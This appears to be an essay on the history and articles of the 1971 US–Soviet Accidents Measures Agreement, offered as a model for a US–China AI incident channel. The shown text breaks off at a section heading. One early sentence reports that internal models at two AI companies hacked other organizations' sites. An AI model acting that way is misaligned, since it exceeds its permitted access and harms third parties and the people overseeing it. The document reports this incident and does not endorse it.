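# The 1971 US–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement as a model for AI incident notification

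## Nuclear accidents, safeguards and the hotline before 1969

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, known as the Accidents Measures Agreement, in Washington on 30 September 1971. Each government promised to maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, to tell the other at once about certain dangerous incidents and unexplained warnings, and to announce some missile launches in advance. The Federation of American Scientists traces the pact to side discussions in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969. The agreement has no end date and was still in force in January 2020, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

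Artificial intelligence has given people a new reason to read the 1971 agreement. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed that Washington and Beijing sign an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modeled on it. In Ruhl's hypothetical scenario, an American autonomous weapon malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the US military wants Chinese forces to know quickly that nobody ordered what they are seeing. In July 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organizations' sites, and in September the United States and China agreed to set up a line for AI incidents.

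An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, 2026) uses a narrower definition for its proposed channel, covering only events that endanger life or property and demand an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes problems such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. Much of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

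### Accidents, unauthorized use and false alarms

The 1971 agreement arose from the fear of a nuclear war that no government had decided to start. Such a war could begin with accidental use, in which a fault or mistake launches or detonates a weapon. It could begin with unauthorized use, in which someone, such as a rogue officer or soldiers who have seized a bomb, deliberately uses a weapon without permission. It could also begin with a false alarm, in which the radars, satellites and computers of an early warning system report an attack when none is under way.

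Better engineering makes accidents rarer and locks make unauthorized use harder, but neither does much to help a commander who sees a false radar track and needs credible information from the other side. One danger can also lead to another. In 1959 Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, produced a safety study, apparently written by a young physicist named Carl Carlson. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes the study's worst case, in which people mistake an accident for "the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war".

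Two years later the United States came close to having such an accident. It kept nuclear-armed B-52 bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Both bombs had their arming switches set to "safe", but the break-up performed several steps that a person normally had to carry out. It pulled the safing pins out of the first bomb, including those on the generator that supplied electric power, and the fuzing sequence began. That bomb landed mostly intact, and its switch, still on "safe", prevented an explosion. The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also wrecked the electrical contacts needed for detonation.

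Parker F. Jones, who ran Sandia's weapons safety department, concluded in a 1969 memo that three of the first bomb's four safety devices had failed and that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, as Arms Control Wonk (2013) reports. It is hard to take much comfort from this, because the same type of switch had failed in other incidents, according to the National Security Archive, and a hard knock had turned the one in the second bomb.

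Two later crashes bore more directly on relations with Moscow. In January 1968 a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near the American air base at Thule, Greenland, and its four bombs broke apart and scattered radioactive debris. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, kept a B-52 flying over Thule's missile-warning station at all times so that, if the station went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether it had been attacked. If a bomb had exploded near the station, headquarters would have lost both the radar and the crew, and a Soviet strike would have been the natural explanation. The Pentagon ended these airborne alert flights after the crash.

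The other accident, in January 1966, shows how governments tried to keep such news quiet, a habit that conflicts with a duty to notify a rival. A B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares, and one of its hydrogen bombs was lost in the Mediterranean for months. American policy was neither to confirm nor to deny the presence of nuclear weapons overseas, and the Spanish government did not want the nuclear side mentioned. So Air Force press officers told reporters that searchers had still not found "the thing that is not a bomb".

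### The safeguards each state built alone

Early American bombs were visibly safe because crews kept the fissile material in a separate capsule until it was time to arm the weapon. In the late 1950s the United States moved to sealed-pit weapons, with the fissile core permanently inside. These were ready for immediate use, but a crash could now spread plutonium or worse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor". Carlson was more candid, and wrote that keeping weapons ready for use made safety a matter of "playing percentages". Notification was a problem within the US government before it became one between the United States and the Soviet Union. Carlson had to press reluctant armed services for accident data, and he recommended a channel that would report every accident to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for the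 weapons' design.

Designers worked on the bomb itself. A nuclear weapon's conventional explosive has to go off in a precisely coordinated way to compress the core, whereas a fire or a bullet is likely to set it off at one spot. A weapon is "one-point safe" if a detonation that starts at one spot produces practically no nuclear explosion. The Department of Defense now requires that the chance of such a detonation producing a yield above four pounds of TNT be no more than one in a million. It applies the same limit to the chance of a premature detonation in any credible accident. After the crashes of the 1960s, officials had adopted an earlier, looser version of these rules, which set an annual risk of one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. These figures were more targets than measurements. In the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers found that they could not predict how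 weapons would behave in some accident conditions, and picked out four types for urgent review.

American officials also feared that an ally might seize one of the nuclear weapons the United States had placed with NATO forces in Europe, or that a deranged soldier might fire one. According to a separate National Security Archive document collection, President Kennedy wondered whether American control over these weapons even satisfied the law. In June 1962, he signed the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which required coded locks, which became known as permissive action links, on all weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them.

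Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had set out four things such a lock might achieve, each harder than the one before:

1. stop a single psychotic individual;
2. meet the legal and political requirement of American control;
3. prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in high tension or in combat;
4. make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had captured it.

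Wiesner thought the available hardware would probably settle the first and would deter the third. The fourth needed further work on weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock.

The better version was an electro-mechanical switch that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. For bombs that could not easily take one, technicians would fit a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Any level of command could hold the number. Wiesner noted that in an emergency, headquarters could give it to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would be as ready as it had been before the lock was fitted, though it would also be as exposed to unauthorized use. War on the Rocks has similarly argued that plans for limited nuclear strikes require flexibility for fighting but tight control to prevent unauthorized launches, so the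 danger is worst in a crisis.

Other safeguards concerned people. Under the two-person rule, nobody may work on or arm a nuclear weapon without a second qualified person present who could spot a wrong move. The armed services also screened those who handled weapons for signs of instability or unreliability. In February 1959 General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, cited the "Two-Man Policy" as one reason he thought the chance of an accidental detonation was extremely remote. Power had reservations about some of the mechanical controls, which he weighed against the need to react quickly, and he objected to the lanyards that crews used to pull out safing pins. Lanyards pulled out the pins at Goldsboro when the aircraft broke up.

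Historians know less about the Soviet side. Pavel Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, writes that the Soviet military at first stored warheads away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Releasing them required an order from the high command, with a code that the unit checked against one the General Staff had distributed beforehand. The weapons had no American-style blocking devices until much later. Podvig finds no indication that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons aboard, which removes the most obvious way for an accident like Goldsboro to have happened there. Naval weapons were harder to control this way because crews had them on board. For other weapons, separate storage was a strong safeguard while missiles took a long time to prepare, but a weaker one once they stood ready to fire. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*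 describes a later command system whose design rules out accidental or unauthorized launch orders. Neither American nor Soviet officials could check the other side's safeguards.

### The 1963 hotline

Locks and safety switches could not help a government explain itself once something had gone wrong. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how poor communications between Washington and Moscow were. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled handing his telegrams to a Western Union messenger and praying that the man would not stop on the way to chat with a girl.

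Messages from Moscow were also slow. On 26 October a messenger brought a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, to the American embassy at 4:43 in the afternoon, Moscow time. The embassy translated it and cabled it to the White House, where it arrived at 9:15 that evening, Washington time, about eleven and a half hours later going by the times recorded on *Khrushchev to Kennedy (1962)*. Time magazine reported in 1963 that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours, which understated the delay. A second, tougher message arrived before the White House had finished a reply. In the end the two leaders negotiated partly through the news media. Kennedy begins his answer of 28 October, in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), by explaining that he is replying to a broadcast because the official text has not reached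 him.

The same telegram contains a kind of incident report. Khrushchev had complained that an American aircraft had crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotsk Peninsula at the height of the crisis. Kennedy replied that the plane was unarmed, that it had been sampling the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests, and that the pilot had made a serious navigational error on the way back from the North Pole. This was the right sort of information, but Kennedy gave it only in answer to a complaint, after the Soviet side had had to decide what the aircraft was.

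The idea of a direct line predated the Cuban missile crisis. The strategist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, editor of the magazine *Parade*, proposed it to American officials in 1958, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). Talks stalled until the crisis. The two governments then signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August.

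The hotline used teletype, in which an operator types a message and a machine prints it at the other end. The negotiators chose it over the telephone because a phone call invites hasty replies, outbursts and mistranslation. Each side wrote in its own language, and the two governments exchanged teleprinters so that each could print the other's alphabet. The main circuit ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline (2012)* reports that a Danish bulldozer operator once cut the cable and that a Finnish farmer ploughed it up. For secrecy, a machine combined each message with a tape of random characters as long as the message, and the operators destroyed the tape after use. This method is unbreakable if the operators follow it correctly. Because the machine was an ordinary commercial product, neither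 government had to show the other its own ciphers.

The line carried 66 words a minute. At that speed, a 3,000-word letter, roughly the length of Khrushchev's, would take about 45 minutes to send, not counting translation. The line could not carry maps or photographs until the 1980s.

The hotline was first used in a crisis in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. When the first message arrived, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, discovered that the line ended in the Pentagon, not at the White House as he had thought. Over six days the leaders exchanged 19 messages, none longer than 500 words. The Soviet side opened every exchange except one on 8 June, which the Americans began after Israeli forces attacked the US intelligence ship *Liberty*. That exchange comes closest to the kind of notice the 1971 agreement later provided for. The State Department's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* credits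 the line with preventing possible misunderstanding of American fleet movements during the war. Simon and Simon judge the rest of its use less favourably. They find that Moscow treated the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many, and that it was a poor channel for negotiating, partly because its speed left leaders no time to gather information they might have obtained through slower diplomacy. That criticism applies less to a short factual notice, which needs speed and very little bargaining.

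The hotline had no rule about when to use it. American negotiators had argued in December 1962 that, beyond reserving the line for emergencies, it was neither necessary nor desirable to list the situations in advance. The 1963 memorandum required each government to keep its end working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require either government to send a message.

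## How the agreement was negotiated, 1969–1971

The 1971 agreement, which included a rule about when to use the hotline set up eight years earlier, came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The SALT delegations met alternately in Helsinki and Vienna to discuss the missiles and bombers with which each country could destroy the other, and the anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) designed to shoot down incoming missiles. Gerard Smith led the American delegation and Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet one. Both governments were worried about accidental war. Their delegates began discussing it alongside the main business in the early sessions, according to the short history that accompanies the text in the State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971).

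### The Soviet list of April 1970

The second round opened in Vienna in April 1970, and the Soviet side set out its ideas first. On 30 April Semenov called for the two governments to take "organizational and technical measures", some jointly and some separately, against accidental and unauthorized launches. He wanted them to settle in advance what each would do if such a launch happened. He also wanted measures to make it less likely that a "provocative attack by a third party" would start a war. His only concrete example was a geographical limit on missile submarine patrols.

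The idea of keeping submarines further from the coast made some sense as a safety measure, because a missile fired from just offshore arrives within minutes and a longer flight gives officers more time to check a doubtful warning. But American submarines had to patrol within range of Soviet targets to work as a deterrent, so a boundary that kept them out of range would in effect have been an arms limit.

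On 30 April President Nixon announced that American troops were going into Cambodia. A few days later Georgi Arbatov, a Soviet official whom the Americans thought close to the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that Moscow might have to break off SALT if the bombing went on. The Soviet delegation then harshly attacked the American arms proposals on 6 May. In *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation*, Smith (1970) told Nixon the same day that the attack was the least one could have expected, and that the Americans still planned to present their views on accidents the following week.

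### The third-country clause

By early July Semenov had handed Smith a note at a concert proposing a clause on provocative attacks, which caused the main dispute of the negotiation. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, discussed the clause with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, at the White House on 9 July. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger described it as almost suggesting a US–Soviet alliance against countries that had committed provocative acts.

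Kissinger told Dobrynin that he saw the accidental war problem on two levels. One was the technical means of notification, which Washington was studying and which he did not expect to cause much trouble. The other was political, because some of the cooperation Moscow had in mind would significantly change the postwar international order.

The distinction is sensible. A government that gives notice only has to report what it knows, while one that has promised a joint response has to agree with its main rival, probably within hours, about who attacked, whether the attack counts as a provocation and what to do to the culprit. If the two governments disagree, each may suspect the other of protecting a friend or using the incident as a pretext.

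Dobrynin replied that the delegation in Vienna had written the clause, that he had had doubts about it himself, and that Moscow would drop it if the Americans objected. But he also said that what mattered politically to the Soviet Union was an agreement on provocative attack, whatever became of individual clauses. Moscow was probably testing how far the Americans would go, since it was ready to give up the wording but not the subject.

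Semenov had spoken only of a "third party", which left unclear whom Moscow had in mind. Three other countries had nuclear weapons in 1970: Britain and France, which were American allies, and China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops on their common border the year before. There is good evidence that Washington was thinking of China. In June Kissinger had reported to Nixon that the Soviet idea of a limited agreement was to restrict ABMs to defence against attacks by third countries. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside the sentence, according to the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* record. He was commenting on missile defence, a different proposal from the one in Semenov's note, but he evidently took "third country" to mean China.

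American intelligence analysts would have found that reading natural. The CIA's *Soviet Thinking About the Danger of a Sino-US Rapprochement* describes Soviet leaders who saw China as an urgent threat and feared that American gestures towards Beijing would turn Chinese strength further against them. According to the CIA, Moscow felt free to adopt new policies towards the United States, including SALT, only after it had calmed the 1969 conflict with China.

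Most of this evidence comes from the American side, however. Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, a later collection of documents from both governments, recalled an "insistent Soviet concern about Chinese intentions" in his talks with Dobrynin between 1969 and 1971. He conceded that Dobrynin's own reports mention conversations about China less often and convey little of that insistence. Kissinger suggested that Dobrynin may have reported on China through a separate channel. That is possible, but so is a simpler explanation, which is that Kissinger heard more about China than Dobrynin meant to say. The anti-Chinese reading of the clause still seems to me the best one available

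, though it remains an inference from what American officials wrote.

Washington's refusal was less blunt than later summaries suggest. On 9 July Kissinger said that Nixon had read the clause with the greatest care and thought its political side the most significant, so the two governments should handle it at a higher level than SALT. He linked it to a procedure he had suggested in April for reaching an understanding on fundamental issues. So he was rejecting the clause as a SALT proposal while using it to draw Moscow into wider talks. Dobrynin evaded the invitation and offered to discuss the Middle East.

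Eleven days later Kissinger proposed an agreement without the clause. According to the record of their 20 July meeting, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*, he told Dobrynin he was willing to separate the questions that concerned only their two countries from those that affected others. He gave unauthorized missile launches and mass flights of bombers as examples of the first kind, and said there might be a "limited technical agreement" on these. Dobrynin promised to get back to him.

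The reasons for leaving out third countries grew stronger over the following year. In July 1971 Nixon announced that he would visit China, and a pact with Moscow against "provocative" countries would have hurt relations with Beijing before the visit. It would also have alarmed the British and French, because it would have covered their weapons as well as China's.

### Separating accidents from arms limits

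With the third-country clause out of the way, the main obstacle was Nixon's decision that any SALT agreement must limit offensive weapons and ABMs together. The Soviet Union was starting work on new groups of SS-9 and SS-11 missiles, and Kissinger argued that limiting ABMs alone would leave Minuteman, the American land-based missile force, exposed to a first strike. Dobrynin replied that Kissinger knew the Soviet Union did not intend one. Kissinger said he did not know that, and that what mattered was what reasonable people could deduce from the weapons.

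Dobrynin asked why they should not settle for a partial accord. He spoke of "the accidental war part of the agreement", so he seems to have meant a package of ABM limits and accident measures. Kissinger answered that Washington would not let the defensive half of SALT go ahead without the offensive half, and that offending clauses were not the issue. Accident measures had little to do with that argument, but they were caught up in it, and Smith had instructions not to split anything off.

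Smith also had no authority to negotiate the limited agreement that Kissinger had floated, so Kissinger told Dobrynin that the two of them would have to do it themselves. Kissinger kept tight control of SALT in general. In April 1970 Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a member of his staff, had threatened to leave because Kissinger had shut him out of the substantive preparations. In January 1971 Kissinger used the same private channel to Dobrynin to try to break the deadlock over ABMs, and, according to *Nixon and Arms Control*, he and Nixon did not tell senior national security officials that these talks existed.

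The SALT delegations ultimately negotiated the accident agreement in the ordinary way, setting up two special working groups. One worked on how the governments would exchange information after a nuclear incident, and the other on improving the hotline. By the summer of 1971 the groups had resolved the main issues, and the delegations sent both drafts to their governments.

By then the dispute over the package had eased. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would concentrate on an ABM agreement and work out certain limits on offensive weapons along with it. Moorer (1971) wrote in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* that this framework could conceivably lead to a fairly early agreement when talks resumed in Helsinki on 8 July. Moscow had now accepted some link between the two kinds of weapon, so Washington could probably agree to the accident measures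 separately without weakening its bargaining position.

It did so within a month of the delegates' return to Helsinki. On 3 August Sonnenfeldt, who had stayed on, sent Kissinger new instructions for Smith. A memorandum dated 4 August, in the National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), authorized Smith to tell the Soviet delegation that the United States would conclude the agreement "without waiting for the completion of other agreements in SALT". Smith could initial the working group's text once Washington had approved it.

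The President reserved the final decision on timing, publicity and the manner of signing, and he would not sign until his officials had consulted the allies and Congress. The document was to be an executive agreement, which a president can conclude without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. This form suited a pact that did not limit forces, and it allowed a quick signature.

### What the negotiators left out

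Very little of Semenov's list survived in its original form. The final agreement omitted the submarine limits and joint safeguards, and each government promised only to maintain and improve its own arrangements "as it deems necessary". Kissinger's mass bomber flights no longer appeared as a separate item, and the agreement requires advance notice only of missile launches.

The third-country problem influenced the agreement's text. The preamble declares that the agreement is "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country", which could reassure Beijing, London and Paris. The duty to report an unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation also extends beyond the two parties' own weapons. If a bomb of unknown origin went off in a way that risked war between them, Washington and Moscow would have to share information, but neither would have to help the other punish whoever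 was responsible.

The negotiators left other points vague. They set no deadline in hours or minutes for "immediate" notice, and most of the duties apply only to events that could create a risk of nuclear war, so the government that knows of an event judges whether it has to report it. A stricter text would have needed a list of reportable events, and to write one, each side would have had to discuss its weapons, alarms and command procedures in some detail with the country it most wanted to hide them from.

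The same secrecy helps explain why the agreement has no verification provisions. To check that Soviet safeguards worked, American inspectors would have had to study Soviet locks, codes and launch procedures, and Soviet inspectors would have expected the same access. That knowledge would have been useful to anyone planning to disable the other side's forces. The two governments settled for a promise to consult about how the agreement was working.

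There was also less to gain from cheating than under an arms limit, where a country that cheats can end up with more missiles. A country that hides an accidental launch risks its rival mistaking the launch for an attack and retaliating. This reasoning is weaker for an accident that the other side is unlikely to notice, where silence mainly avoids embarrassment. It also does not rule out a false notice, in which an attacker passes off the first missile as a mistake. Inspectors could have done little about that, and the agreement did not require either side to believe a notice or switch off its radars.

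### Signature and the satellite hotline

US Secretary of State William Rogers and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko signed the agreement in Washington on 30 September 1971, less than two months after Smith received his new instructions. It took effect immediately. The main SALT agreements were not ready until the Moscow summit of May 1972.

Rogers and Gromyko signed the second working group's hotline agreement on the same day. The 1963 cable had proved easy to cut, so the agreement added two satellite circuits. The United States would provide one through Intelsat, an international satellite organization, and the Soviet Union would provide the other through its own Molniya II satellites. Each country would have more than one terminal, and the cable would stay as a backup.

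The two agreements were linked because the Accidents Measures Agreement made the hotline the main route for urgent notices. But the satellite circuits did not enter service until January 1978, so for more than six years a government reporting an accident would have had to rely on the older equipment.

When Nixon announced in October that he would go to Moscow, Kissinger cited the agreement on accidental war, along with progress on SALT and Berlin, to justify the trip.

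The agreement was narrow. If a Soviet missile were launched by accident, both governments would want Washington to know that nobody had ordered it. The same was true in reverse for an American missile, so a notice would help the sender as well as the recipient. Neither side had to give up a missile, move a submarine or let in an inspector. The two governments could agree on notification while they were still arguing about almost everything else in SALT.

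## What the 1971 agreement requires

The Accidents Measures Agreement has nine articles, most of them only a sentence or two long. Articles 8 and 9 cover its unlimited duration and its entry into force on signature. The other seven contain the duties, which in the State Department's text come to this:

| Article | What triggers the duty | Who owes it | How soon | What that government judges for itself |
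|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safeguards | Nothing; it applies all the time | Each government, for weapons under its control | Continuously | Which arrangements are necessary |
| 2: notice of a possible detonation | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident in which a nuclear weapon might go off, with a risk of nuclear war | Both governments | Immediately | Whether there is a risk of nuclear war |
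| 2: making the weapon safe | The same incident | The weapon's owner | Immediately | Which measures to take |
| 3: notice about warning systems | An unidentified object on a missile warning system, or signs of interference, with a risk of war between the two countries | The government that notices | Immediately | Whether there is a risk of nuclear war |
| 4: notice of launches | A planned launch that will leave national territory towards the other country | The launching government | In advance | How far in advance, and in what detail |
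| 5: conduct | Any other unexplained nuclear incident | Each government | No time stated | How to avoid being misread, and whether to share or request information |
| 6: hotline | An urgent message | The sender | No time stated | Whether the message is urgent |
| 7: consultation | Agreement by both governments to consult | Both governments | No time stated | Whether to consult |

### Safeguards

Article 1 is the easiest promise to keep, because each government is judged only against its own "existing" arrangements. Each side undertakes "to maintain and to improve, as it deems necessary," its safeguards, but "as it deems necessary" could apply to both verbs or only to "improve". If it applies only to "improve", a government that removed the locks from its weapons without replacing them would break the agreement. The official summary, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces,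 supports the looser reading, in which each side takes the measures it considers necessary both to maintain and to improve its safeguards. On that reading, little short of gross negligence seems likely to count as a breach.

The article covers weapons under a government's control, wherever they are. American bombs at NATO bases in Europe were therefore Washington's responsibility as long as Washington really controlled them, and Kennedy had worried in 1962 about whether it did. Neither government has to tell the other what its safeguards are.

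### The owner's duty and the observer's duty

Article 2 requires both governments to give notice of a possible detonation, but only the weapon's owner must make "every effort" to render the weapon harmless or destroy it without causing damage. An owner that makes every effort but fails has still complied. The other government gets no right to help, examine the wreckage or shoot the weapon down.

"Possible detonation" can mean one that may already have happened, such as an unexplained flash over the ocean, or may be about to happen, such as a bomb in a burning aircraft. The article does not mention a nuclear yield, so it may also cover a bomb whose conventional explosive goes off and scatters plutonium. For most accidents, the risk of war would matter more than these questions of wording. Moscow was unlikely to mistake the loss of a bomb off Palomares in 1966 for an attack. The crash at Thule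 would have been a much stronger case for notice because it happened close to a missile-warning station.

Article 3 requires each government to notify the other when it detects something unusual, even if nothing of its own has gone wrong and the other government is its main suspect. For example, the United States must notify the Soviet Union if an American radar picks up an object that nobody can identify, or if a warning station goes silent and shows signs of interference.

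An owner usually knows whose weapon is involved and whether anyone gave an order, so it can explain what happened, while an observer can only describe what it has seen and hope for an explanation. An owner may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or hide a weakness in its forces. An observer may keep quiet because reporting an object reveals what its radars can detect and, if the object is part of an attack, lets the attacker know that the defender has noticed.

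Article 3 does not oblige the government that receives such a notice to reply. If the object were a Soviet satellite breaking up, Soviet officials would have good reason to say so, but the nearest thing to a legal duty would be the general promise in Article 5 to avoid misinterpretation. It is also unclear whether Article 3 covers a computer fault that puts non-existent missiles on a screen, since the system would have reported an object without detecting one.

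### Who decides whether there is a risk of war

Articles 2 and 3 require immediate notice only if an event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". Only Article 3 adds "between the two countries". Read literally, Article 2 would require Moscow to notify Washington if a Soviet warhead threatened to go off near the Chinese border and start a war between Moscow and Beijing. The negotiators probably did not intend this, given how firmly the Americans had resisted bringing third countries into the agreement.

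"Could" sets a low threshold, because a government need only think war possible, not likely. Articles 2 and 3 also lack the phrases that explicitly let each government decide, "as it deems necessary" in Article 1 and "in its view" in Article 5. So the legal test looks objective, and one government could accuse the other of misjudging a risk. In practice, the government with the information makes the judgment, and if it stays silent, the other may never learn of the risk.

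Even an honest government would find it hard to judge whether to give notice. An accident is most likely to lead to war if the other side misreads it, so the government has to guess what its rival can see. If an American bomber burned on a runway, Washington would not know whether a Soviet satellite had picked up the fire, or how nervous Soviet commanders were that week. The same fire might be harmless in a quiet month but dangerous in a crisis, when a government would also least want to admit that it had nearly lost control of a weapon.

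This requirement also leaves a loophole. A government can reason that an accident it has hidden well creates no risk of war and needs no notice, because nobody abroad can mistake it for an attack without noticing it. That reading is defensible in an agreement meant to prevent war rather than to expose bad safety records. But it makes the duty weakest where the other side cannot detect an accident independently. Staying silent is also risky, because the other side may later pick up radiation or unusual radio traffic and have to work out for itself what happened.

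The agreement also does not specify whether "immediately" runs from the event itself or from when someone who can speak for the government learns of it. Only the later starting point is workable, because officials cannot report an event they have not heard about. But it allows a base commander who withholds the news for a day to delay the notice without the government having clearly broken its promise.

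### Launches, other incidents and the hotline

Article 4 requires the launching government to give notice even if it is sure that the flight will alarm nobody. The duty depends on the flight plan, which that government knows, rather than on a judgment of risk, so there is less to argue about. It applies to "any" missile, with or without a nuclear warhead, but only if the missile will leave the country's territory in the direction of the other country. A missile that flies thousands of miles and lands inside the country that fired it is therefore exempt. The text does not specify how directly a missile must fly towards the other country to count, or how the rule applies to a missile fired from a submarine in the open sea, which starts outside national territory. A warning an hour beforehand, with no target area, would comply. The two governments later required at least 24 hours' notice and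 listed what each notice must contain, in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988).

Article 5 is a catch-all for other "unexplained nuclear incidents" and the only article about how a government should act before it knows what has happened. For example, an American president who does not know what has exploded in the Atlantic may want to get bombers into the air at once, but Article 5 obliges him to consider how Moscow would interpret that. In these cases, each government may share or request information but does not have to. Governments can ask each other questions without a treaty, so the permission to ask has little legal effect, though it may make an inquiry seem less like an accusation.

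Article 6 calls for "primary use" of the hotline in urgent cases, which allows another route if the line is down. A government can send routine messages, such as notice of a launch planned for next month, through its embassy.

### Consultation without inspection or penalties

Article 7 provides for consultations "as mutually agreed", which on its own would let either government decline an awkward meeting. The two governments improved on this in December 1972 by creating the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met in Geneva. Its main work was to carry out the SALT agreements signed that May (the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles). The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) also put it in charge of consultations under Article 7. The commission had to meet at least twice a year, and either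 country's commissioner could call an extra session.

Members of the Standing Consultative Commission could discuss unclear events as well as suspected violations. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), its business included "possibly ambiguous" situations and misunderstandings about what the agreements required. This suited the 1971 agreement because a missing notice might reflect a different view of the risk rather than bad faith.

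At American prompting, the commission also spent 1975 and 1976 negotiating a protocol to make the immediate notices easier and faster to send. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, described the work in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). In his prepared statement he dated the protocol's entry into force to March 1977, while an official history printed with the hearing gives September 1976. By either date, the procedures were settled about five years after the two governments promised to notify each other "immediately". In June 1985 the commission produced a "common understanding" on the 1971 agreement and another on the ABM Treaty. An American official said that they "break no new ground", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*.

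The commission met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Sidney Graybeal, Buchheim's predecessor, told the senators that privacy let the two sides clear up a doubtful event before outsiders decided it was a violation. He also thought it important to raise doubts early, because leaving them unresolved would undermine the agreement. But privacy also meant that a missed notice could have come up in Geneva without the public hearing of it. Graybeal mentioned eight complaints that the United States had raised about the SALT agreements, and the four he considered most important concerned Soviet radars, missiles, silos and the dismantling of old launchers.

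The only remedy the two governments set up was a complaint in this commission. Besides having no inspections, the agreement names no court or arbitrator to rule on disputes and sets no penalty for a government that fails to give notice. A complaint could also prompt one in return. Buchheim told the senators that the Soviet side insisted on roughly equal numbers of compliance questions about each country, and that if Soviet conduct was getting too much attention, it would find something for the Americans to defend.

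### A test missile goes off course

Suppose that in 1975 the Soviet Union fires a test missile with a dummy warhead from Soviet Kazakhstan towards a target area on its Kamchatka Peninsula. The guidance fails, and the missile flies on towards Alaska, where American warning systems detect it.

Article 1 is of little help because it concerns the use of nuclear weapons, and a missile without a nuclear warhead may not count as one. Even if the article applied, Moscow would decide for itself whether its test range needed better safeguards.

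In this case, the Article 2 duty to notify oddly applies more clearly to the country watching the missile than to the country that fired it. Soviet officials know that the missile cannot cause a nuclear explosion, so they can argue that there is no possible detonation to report and no nuclear weapon to destroy. American officers do not know this, so to them the launch is an unexplained incident that may well involve a nuclear detonation. If the missile carried a live warhead, Moscow would plainly have to give notice and try to destroy the missile.

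Article 3 requires the Americans to report the object only if they have not identified it. If they decide that it is an attacking Soviet missile, it is arguably no longer "unidentified", so the duty to report would lapse when a message might be most useful.

Article 4 did not require advance notice because the Soviet Union had planned a flight that stayed within its own territory. If the planned flight had extended over the open Pacific toward the United States, US officials would already have known that a test was due and could have considered it as an innocent explanation.

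Article 5 is the only remaining notification provision that might cover a stray unarmed Soviet missile, and it applies only if the missile counts as a nuclear incident. Under it, Moscow "may" tell Washington what has happened. Both governments must also act in ways that the other is unlikely to misread. Silence would be hard to reconcile with that duty, although it could be argued that silence is not an action. Any message would go by hotline under Article 6. A short one would print within a minute or so, but translating it and getting it to someone who could call off a response would take longer. If the crisis passed, the two governments could discuss the failure in Geneva under Article 7.

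Soviet leaders would almost certainly send the message anyway, for their own safety. But the agreement would oblige them to do so only indirectly, even though this is close to the kind of accident people feared in 1971. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "nuclear". Articles 3 and 4 can apply to objects and missiles that carry no nuclear weapon, but the agreement imposes no general duty to report non-nuclear accidents. If a conventional missile went astray and sank the other side's warship, Article 2 would not require a notice, even if the sinking was likely to start a war.

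## False alarms and weapons accidents, 1972–1986

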